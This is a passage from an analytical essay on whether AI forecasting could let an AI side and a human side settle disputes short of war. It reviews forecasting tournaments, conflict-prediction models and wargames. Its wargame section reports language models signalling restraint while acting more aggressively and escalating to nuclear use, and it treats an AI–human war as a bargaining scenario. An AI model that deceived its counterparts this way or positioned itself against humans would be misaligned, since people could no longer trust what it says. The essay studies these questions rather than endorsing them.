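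Settlement could become harder if AI systems get good at predicting their own success. Suppose a war would be decided by a single break-in of about the difficulty just described. The human side knows only GPT-5's general record and puts the AI side's chance of winning at 50%. The AI side knows that this is one of the tasks at which it always succeeds, so it puts its chance at 100%. With estimates that far apart, the two sides can settle only if war would destroy at least a third of the disputed value. If the AI side knew no more than the human side, it would also put its chance at 50%, and they could settle however little war would destroy.

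The AI side would then have to prove what it knows without showing the human side which weaknesses to repair. Developers already face a milder version of this problem. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks, on condition that Anthropic could remove confidential material from the report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Opponents on the edge of war would not cooperate as METR and Anthropic did.

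A simpler number might be easier to share. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, taken before the later stages of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the proposal but notes that scores from different developers are hard to compare and leave out everything a model learns in later training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although a change in how the models divide up text may distort the comparison. Yet GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, while GPT-5.2's was about 6 hours by Lee's account.

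## Forecasting tournaments: how accurate AI forecasters are

Forecasting tournaments directly measure how well an AI system predicts events, which capability tests don't. The organisers ask entrants for probabilities, wait for the outcomes, and score everyone by the same rule.

Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting platform, says its live contests for AI forecasters resist contamination because nobody knows the answers when the entrants forecast. Testing AI systems on past events would be quicker, but their training data may contain the outcomes, and a search may turn up articles written afterwards. Bots in a live contest could still copy from better forecasters, so Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' predictions from them.

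Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts rates and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average well below that over many questions is a sign of skill or of easy questions.

### ForecastBench

The main evidence that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's live benchmark, with 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program generates the other half, the "dataset" questions, from regularly updated figures such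 as share prices and economic statistics. The overall score averages the scores on the two halves.

AI systems and humans have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, uses the benchmark's published code to explain the adjustment for market questions. The institute takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. If a forecaster says 80%, the market says 70% and the event happens, the result is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative average means the forecaster did better than the market.

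The institute then adds back the market's average error, takes the square root and subtracts the result from 1. Epoch AI explains that on this scale, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The superforecasters' average on market questions is −0.0173. Adding the market's average error of 0.0769 gives 0.0596. The square root of that is about 0.244, so their score is 75.6%.

The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who made their predictions once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had answers.

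The Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for this system, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is good evidence of a difference, but the tests may have had too little data to detect one.

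Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus gives these figures for August 2026:

| Forecaster | Market score | Average error compared with the market's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6% | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Anyone who copied the price shown | 70.9% | +0.0076 | not given |

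The first two intervals overlap almost completely. The copier scores worse than the market because the price shown to forecasters is ten days older than the one the institute uses for scoring.

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard in July. Early rankings can change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March and that three of them had fallen below by mid-April, as more answers came in.

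### Disputes over the parity claim

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the question. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although earlier research found that teams consistently beat individuals. AI has not equalled the superforecasters in Good Judgment's own work for clients, though the company says the sample is small.

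The institute had listed the age of the baseline among its own caveats, saying that the statistical comparison grows less reliable over time. It also said that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another round with the same design would only produce a new baseline that would become outdated in turn.

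Some of the apparent decline in human performance comes from how the score is calculated. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3% in April to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed and their error relative to the market's was still −0.0173. Dominus found that the score fell because the pool of questions had become harder, which raised the average error that the institute adds back.

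Critics also ask whether the AI systems are forecasting or just copying market prices. Both humans and AI systems see the market price for each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions. Seeing the price helps weaker systems a lot. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the tools that tournament entrants can use, score 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, but they would have scored 70.9% by submitting the price unchanged.

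Dominus tested whether 527 entries had improved on the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because a few entries will look good by luck, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Before the correction, 437 were clearly worse and two were significantly better. If the 90 entries that were not clearly worse were really equal to the market, chance alone would be expected to put about two of them significantly ahead.

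Those two were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that they should be tested separately because other people had already singled them out, and both pass (p = 0.004 and 0.017). This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the human comparison from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already near the top of the leaderboard, and much of the same data then went into Dominus's test.

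The institute told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the market price on the due date because the entrants' makers can use tools to get current information. It had also already published the advantage of seeing prices when Dominus wrote about it. Dominus mainly objects to how other people repeat the parity claim. The two findings are compatible, because AI systems can be as accurate as superforecasters even if neither group is much more accurate than the market.

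According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared AI, superforecasters and the market on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did only as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the AI's forecast fell below 90%. This is a small test, since there are only about eight such decisions a year. But it raises a problem for forecasts of war, because an AI that does well by following market prices may have no good price to follow when it estimates p.

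### The Metaculus contests

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the cup had hundreds of entrants and that its questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which suggests either that the techniques are cheap or that luck matters a lot.

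The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Shortly before the Cup ended, the superforecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future that AI's recent tournament successes were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". But he thought AI forecasters were now close to human performance, although a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best humans.

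Metaculus also runs stricter contests between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for their track records. It chooses the bots by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't qualify through luck on the questions it shares with the Pros. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities of yes given by the bots and the Pros. If the bots said 70% and the Pros said 80%, the bots score about −13.

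| Contest | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given |

A score of −20 means that the Pros typically put about 22% more probability on the actual outcome. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.26%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the contest gives no evidence that either team was more accurate.

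These results address part of Good Judgment's criticism. The Pros make new forecasts each season, and Metaculus gives them three days per question and lets them see and discuss each other's predictions. In July 2026 Good Judgment noted that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin". That was no longer true once Metaculus published the spring results in September. Individual Pros still do well. They took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

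Combining more bots doesn't necessarily produce better forecasts. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten. Weak forecasters can make the average forecast worse, and bots that use the same language models and news services may make the same mistakes.

Some AI forecasters also appear to have made a lot of money. According to the Hindustan Times, a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25%, but warns that this could be luck. Many of these claims come from people with forecasts to sell, and those who lost money have less reason to talk about it. With fair bets, a gambler has at most about a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million. But millions of Americans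 use Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If a million people tried, as many as 17 or 18 could succeed by luck alone.

### Why parity falls short of near-perfect foresight

On the 57 market questions with answers, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.083. A well-calibrated forecaster who was always about 91% sure would get roughly the same score and be wrong about one time in eleven. An AI that matched this record would be a very useful adviser, but its forecasts would regularly be wrong.

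Easy questions also raise forecasters' average accuracy. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, which means traders already consider them nearly settled. A dispute close enough that both sides are tempted to go to war would usually be much harder to predict.

Two equally accurate forecasters can also disagree. Suppose each gives either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance that the AI side would win a war, and each is right 80% of the time, but they work from different evidence and make independent mistakes. Both have a Brier score of 0.16, so a tournament would rank them equally. Yet in 32% of disputes, one gives 0.8 and the other gives 0.2. If each side trusts its own forecaster, then in half of those cases, or 16% of all disputes, the AI side's estimate is 60 percentage points higher than the human side's. The two sides can then settle only if war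 would destroy at least three eighths of the disputed value.

Sharing all the evidence would solve this problem, but neither side could be sure that the other had shared everything. If both sides started at 0.5 and then pooled conflicting evidence of equal strength, both would return to 0.5. They could also agree in advance to use one forecaster. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so both sides could probably get forecasts of similar quality.

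Accuracy also falls as events get further away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Market prices also become less accurate with distance. On 3,175 ForecastBench questions, prices from ten days before forecasts were due had a Brier score about 10% worse than prices on the due date (0.0843 versus 0.0767).

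It is hard to say how much of the remaining error a better forecaster could remove. If an event has a 70% chance even for someone who knows everything that can be known in advance, no forecaster can expect a Brier score below 0.21. The market price doesn't seem to reach this limit, since the superforecasters' error was about 17% lower than the market's, though the confidence interval for that difference runs from under 2% to about 35%. As AI forecasters improve, they may show which events are unpredictable and which ones people hadn't learned to predict.

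Tournaments provide little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those resolved so far had short deadlines. The Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks humans still have an advantage in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best evidence on very long-range forecasts is a study of 25-year predictions made by humans.

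Researchers could avoid the wait by removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and asking it about past years. This would bring back the problem of leaked answers, because a few traces of later events in the training data could spoil the test. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a modest live test, a year-long contest in 2027 with about 35 questions, open to AI agents as well as humans.

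### Who would win if war came

Bargaining requires an estimate of p, which is a forecast of what would happen if the two sides went to war. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, so even an accurate one-year forecast would usually not provide that estimate.

About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expect this ability to improve gradually and are preparing a new test.

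A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a negotiator. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats. A decision-maker needs to know how the Democrats' victory would itself change the economy.

War has the same problem. In the earlier single-offer example with a 40% chance of a strong AI side, the AI side wins 60% of the wars that happen, so a forecaster asked "If war breaks out, will the AI side win?" should say 60%. But when the human side decides what to offer, it needs the AI side's chance of winning before anyone has made an offer, which is 42%.

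A forecaster can get closer to the causal answer by splitting the question into cases, here a weak AI side and a strong one, and weighting each case by its current probability. The ordinary conditional forecast gives all the weight to the strong case.

A real war would have many more branches. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether a particular ally joins or a particular weapon works, produce 1,024 combinations. A superforecaster team can charge more than $10,000 for one forecast and take a week, so the full set could cost over $10 million. The forecasting company FutureSearch charges a few dollars per forecast and takes ten minutes, so the full set would cost a few thousand dollars. However, the method works only if the forecaster includes the factors that matter, and the forecaster might not know to include a hidden weapon. At least one company already does something similar, but according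 to Astral Codex Ten, there are no studies of how well it works.

The institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to study causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what would have happened otherwise, which is impossible in real life.

This would let testers check an estimate of p. They could save a game just before a war, ask an AI how likely each side is to win, and play the war 100 times. If the true chance were 50%, each side would usually win between 40 and 60 times, so testers could tell an estimate of 50% from one of 80%. They could also make the two sides fight in games where they would normally have settled. The results could show how much accuracy the AI loses when it goes from ordinary questions to conditional or causal ones, and that loss might be similar in the real world. They wouldn't show how accurate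 the AI is about real wars, which are harder to predict than a game with fixed rules.

### The forecast that nobody can score

If a forecast of who would win persuades both sides to settle, the war doesn't happen and nobody can score the forecast. Conditional prediction markets have the same problem, because they refund all bets when the condition isn't met. A forecaster who prevented wars this way would therefore have almost no record of correctly predicting who would win.

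The few remaining wars wouldn't be enough to show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose the AI side's true chance of winning is 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the AI side wins and 0.64 if it loses, so after one war the worse forecaster has a 50% chance of looking better. It would take about 100 comparable wars to tell a true chance of 0.5 from one of 0.6 with the usual degree of confidence.

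A forecaster who expected both sides to believe its forecast would also risk little by favouring one of them. If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, raising the AI side's forecast chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise its possible share in a settlement from 0.4–0.6 to 0.56–0.76. The two sides may still settle peacefully, and then there would be no war result to show that the forecast was too high.

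The record must therefore come from other questions, such as elections, economic statistics, cyber exercises or smaller disputes. That record is good evidence of general skill, but accuracy can vary with the type of question. In Metaculus's spring contest, the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although these samples were small. Questions about real armed conflicts are closer to the question of who would win an AI–human conflict, and organisers can score many of them within months.

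## Tests on conflict questions and simulated crises

Governments and international organisations such as the United Nations increasingly want forecasts of armed conflict, and some already use them when making decisions. Most of these forecasts come from statistical models trained on records of past violence. The models predict how many people will die in fighting and where. They don't predict who will win, but they are a good test of how predictable war is.

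### Statistical early warning

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS) is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict and runs public forecasting competitions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams forecast how many people would die each month, from July 2024 to June 2025, in conflicts involving at least one government. They could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East, or for both.

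The teams had data only up to April 2024. The organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries.

Hegre and colleagues report that 87% of the monthly records for countries, and 99% of those for the smaller squares, contain no deaths. This makes a single number a poor forecast. Suppose Country A has a 60% chance of 2 deaths next month and Country B has a 1% chance of 120. The average is 1.2 deaths in both cases, but only Country B may be close to a serious war. The organisers therefore asked for up to 1,000 sample outcomes per month. In a full set of 1,000 samples for Country B, 990 would be 0 and 10 would be 120.

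At least one team tuned its model using the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to numbers. For a count of deaths, it is the sum of the model's Brier scores on every question of the form "Will more than k people die?" A lower score is better, as with the Brier score.

Good warnings are hard to recognise with this score. A forecaster who correctly gives Country B a 1% chance of 120 deaths scores 120 × 0.01² = 0.012 in a peaceful month and 120 × 0.99² = 117.6 in a violent one. A forecaster who always predicts zero scores 0 and 120 in the same months. Over many months, their averages are 1.188 and 1.2. The correct warning improves the score by only 1%, so even a very good forecaster of outbreaks would need a long record to stand out.

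Hegre and colleagues wrote before anyone knew the outcomes of this contest, so their evidence about accuracy comes from an earlier contest, in which teams forecast changes in the number of deaths. Most of the models did worse on common measures than a rule that always predicted no change. The best individual models used complex machine learning and a lot of data, but even very sophisticated models tended to miss violence in previously peaceful places.

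Continuing wars are easier to forecast than new ones because next month often resembles this one. Two of the 2023/24 entries used little more than each country's recent death counts. Such a model can do well on a long war but can't predict an outbreak, because a peaceful country's recent counts are all zero. Tension can also build for a long time before fighting starts, so a forecaster has to rely on indirect signs that many peaceful countries share.

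This fits Gartzke's argument that crises turn into wars because of something the participants couldn't see. It could also reflect how few outbreaks there are to learn from. Either way, a first war between AI and humanity would be an outbreak, the kind of event these systems predict worst.

Even a perfect early-warning system wouldn't provide the conditional forecast that bargaining requires. The average forecast for Country B is 1.2 deaths, but someone estimating d, the damage from a war, needs the number of deaths if war occurs, which is 120. The sample outcomes include that number, but they don't show which side would win.

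### Language models against simple rules

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether language models could predict escalation in 22 countries. The models had to predict whether deaths from conflict over a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. English-language media covered some of these countries far more than others, publishing about 0.3 articles on Myanmar and 64 on Israel for each recorded event of political violence or protest.

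The models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which both date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of 2026. They received only the name of the country and the dates, and answered yes or no. Nemkova compared them with three simple methods on the same 660 cases, 132 of which were escalations:

- always answering yes;
- answering yes if deaths in the latest two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before;
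- a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which used eleven facts about recent violence but didn't know which country they came from.

The regression learned from the earliest 60% of each country's months, and the 660 test cases came from the rest.

Nemkova scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations the forecaster caught. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the lightly reported countries, 53 of 210 cases were escalations. A forecaster that always answers yes catches all of them, but only 25% of its alarms are correct, so its F1 is 0.403.

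| Method | Lightly reported countries (210 cases) | Moderately reported countries (330 cases) | Heavily reported countries (120 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 |
| Recent rise in deaths | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 |

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from lightly reported countries. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from heavily reported countries and missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into categories instead of forecasting what would happen in them.

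The results for individual countries support this conclusion, but fit less well with media coverage as the explanation. Llama also predicted escalation every month in Israel, which had the heaviest coverage. GPT-4o predicted it every month in Myanmar, Haiti, Mali and Sudan, among others. Both models seem to have given many countries a fixed label regardless of press coverage, so their forecasts for those countries had no resolution.

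F1 also makes GPT-4o's failure look worse than it may have been. Only 4% of the cases from heavily reported countries were escalations, so a well-calibrated forecaster who gave every month a 4% chance would also have answered no throughout and received an F1 of zero. If Nemkova had asked for probabilities, the results would have shown whether GPT-4o gave escalation a low probability or none. The regression identified all five escalations, but it also raised about 17 false alarms.

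The regression had another advantage because its eleven facts described how violent the latest month had been, information the language models were not given. Nemkova therefore ran a second test in which the models received the number of recorded events in each of three earlier months. With these counts, Llama's overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168, compared with 0.402 for the regression. However, GPT-4o improved in heavily reported countries, where it correctly predicted three of the five escalations.

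Even in this test, the models had less information than the regression. They were asked about deaths but saw counts of events, not deaths, and those counts stopped before the month that the regression used. The study is therefore good evidence that these two models used a short series of numbers badly, but it can't show how a 2026 model would do with the full data or with the search tools that the best tournament forecasters use.

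A simple regression could also help in a dispute because both sides could repeat the calculation and see which facts produced the forecast. This is much harder with a language model.

### A war that began after the models' training

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave newer models much more information. They tested five models on the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began on 28 February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-35B and a small version of Gemini 3.1.

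Li and colleagues chose 11 decision points between 27 February and 6 March, including the first strikes on Iran, an attack on an oil tanker, the shutdown of Qatar's gas production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Iran. At each point, the models received news articles published up to then, without editing or summary. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, but the oldest were dropped once the text reached 480,000 characters.

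The models answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, once each, by giving a probability. Li and colleagues then recorded whether each event had happened by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later. Each model's score is 1 minus the average distance between its probabilities and the outcomes. A probability of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.8.

The models scored 0.72 on average, ranging from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Qwen and Gemini. Answering 50% every time would score 0.50. The models did best on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, averaging 0.79. They averaged 0.67 on questions about other countries joining the war, and the same on questions about leaders' political decisions. Forecasting how an opponent will respond to an offer is closer to these harder questions.

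The published scores also reveal how far the models disagreed on particular questions:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Had it happened when the researchers checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iran | 75% | 90% | Yes |
| Direct British involvement | 15% | 65% | No |
| Iranian withdrawal from non-proliferation commitments | 66% | 95% | No |
| Use of nuclear weapons | 3% | 15% | No |

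The forecasts of US strikes are impressive because the models made them a day before the strikes began, while talks were continuing. But every model also forecast that Iran would probably abandon its non-proliferation commitments, and Iran hadn't done so when the researchers checked. Qwen's and Gemini's forecasts about Britain differed by 50 percentage points after both models received the same articles. A gap that large between two sides' estimates of p could rule out a settlement, even if both had the same information.

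A single model could also give answers that were hard to reconcile. On 27 February, GPT-5.4 put the chance of US strikes at 75%. When asked whether the United States might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, it gave a probability of 60%. The two questions aren't exact opposites, but a government that saw only one answer would get a very different impression depending on which one it saw.

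Unlike the Brier score, the scoring method rewards exaggerated confidence, which makes the models hard to rank. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate a model's score, so GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were more cautious.

There are also signs that later news got into the test. Li and colleagues date the appointment of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, to 3 March. Yet when they gave Claude the material for 28 February and asked whether Iran was likely to retaliate, its answer mentioned his appointment and said that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases. A news outlet may have updated an old article without changing its date. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, which is weaker evidence of forecasting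 skill if the material already reported the retaliation.

Li and colleagues describe their work as a case study, not a benchmark, and it does not compare results with those of human forecasters or simple rules. Always predicting escalation, for example, might have done well because the war kept widening. All 42 questions concern that one war, so a model that correctly predicted its general direction could get many of them right.

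None of the scored questions were about who would win. The closest were unscored questions about how and when the war would end. Around the start of the war, the models mostly predicted that the fighting would ease within two to eight weeks. By 6 March, Gemini predicted that hostilities would last three to six months, and others predicted a pause followed by a frozen conflict. These estimates matter to bargaining because a side that wrongly expects a short war will probably underestimate d.

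### Simulated nuclear crises

The news articles in Li and colleagues' test didn't change in response to the models' predictions. In a real crisis, an opponent adapts, and researchers have used games to study this. Payne's review of earlier work mentions an AI system that learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in 2022. Language models tended to escalate in earlier wargames, and in a 2024 comparison they were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But in many of these wargames, a model made only one decision, so it had no chance to learn how its opponent behaved.

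In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in crises of up to 40 turns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline written into the scenario.

On each turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both models moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each action a number so that he could measure the errors in their predictions. Major conventional operations counted as 80, nuclear posturing as 175, the first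 use of nuclear weapons as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

| Model | Average prediction error, games without a deadline | Average error when it underestimated its opponent | Signals that matched actions | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 172 points | 72–75% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 135 points | 72–75% | 0–4 | 6–2 |
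| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 179 points | 50% | 1–3 | 3–5 |

(The wins and losses leave out games between copies of the same model.)

Payne considers the models generally accurate, but an error of 85 points is almost the distance between major conventional operations and nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 also underestimated its opponents' aggression, by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated it by 55 points.

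The worst mistakes came just before deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It had seen GPT-5.2 make nuclear threats without carrying them out, and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a far less aggressive move than the attack GPT-5.2 launched that turn. In one of them, Gemini wrote that the earlier empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but predicted only a threat.

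These errors are a reason for caution about relying on a forecaster's past record. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint predicted its behavior well until the deadline changed its incentives. A first war between AI and humanity would also put both sides under new pressures, and their earlier behavior might not show how they would respond. Payne notes, however, that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change in behavior.

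### Deception and accidents

Overall, the models did what they had signalled about 70% of the time. Claude's signals were the most misleading when the stakes were high. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in the record of past turns but didn't adapt to it. Better forecasters could have adapted by treating Claude's nuclear signals as the least it would do, although Claude might then have changed its behavior.

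Gemini was unpredictable at every level. During a game against Claude, it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Its opponents trusted it less, and it won only a third of its games against other models.

The case for deliberate deception is weaker in the game that Payne uses to illustrate GPT-5.2's cunning. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear escalation but did much less. On turn 19, it surprised Gemini by choosing an expanded nuclear campaign, but it had accurately signalled that choice. An accident built into the simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. According to Payne's detailed description of the rules, the players saw each other's signals only after both had moved, so Gemini couldn't have used the turn 19 signal as a warning. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had planned to exploit its reputation.

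The accidents also limited how accurate any prediction could be. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. If the chance was 10%, a model that knew exactly what its opponent intended would still be wrong about one nuclear-level move in ten. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the other deliberately.

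### What the rules of the game rewarded

Every game had a winner. Payne says that 86% ended in a knockout, meaning one side gained enough territory to end the game early, though his breakdown by type of game adds up to 19 of 21, or 90%. The side with more territory won the rest. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

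Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules may explain much of it. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Fighting weakened both sides' forces but did not reduce the territory's value, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. The players also had no way to agree to divide the territory and end the game. The game therefore lacked both conditions that make peace attractive in the bargaining model.

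The instructions may also have encouraged aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so the instructions can't account for everything. That is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show that any of them would refuse a settlement if the game offered one.

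Under these rules, accurate prediction helped a model win instead of helping both sides avoid war. In the games without deadlines, Claude had the lowest prediction error and won every game against another model. GPT-5.2's opponents correctly predicted its restraint and took advantage of it. In the bargaining model, they could have used that prediction to gain without fighting, but in Payne's game they could gain only by escalating.

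Games between identical models are a useful test because a copy should be the easiest opponent to understand. When Claude played itself, both sides rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides also found each other credible, but neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Each result comes from a single game, and the scenarios differed. Still, they suggest that a credible promise of restraint calms an opponent but a credible threat may lead it to strike harder, so whether trust leads to peace depends on what each side signals.

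A modified version of the game could test the optimists' claim more directly. Fighting would destroy part of the territory, and the players could agree to divide it at any time. The researchers would play each starting position many times to find out how often each side wins, then give both players that figure in half of the games. If players settled more often when they had this figure, that would be evidence that a shared forecast can prevent a war. However, the players would be language models with nothing real to lose, while in a war between AI and humanity, humans would also have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

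## Experiments with people: when humans accept AI forecasts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and success on parole better than human experts did. Experts who heard about such results were sceptical. Researchers have since measured how much people let a formula or an AI system change their minds. Their experiments give some idea of how much a human side would change its estimate of p in response to an AI's forecast, though they didn't involve predicting who would win a war.

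### Aversion and appreciation

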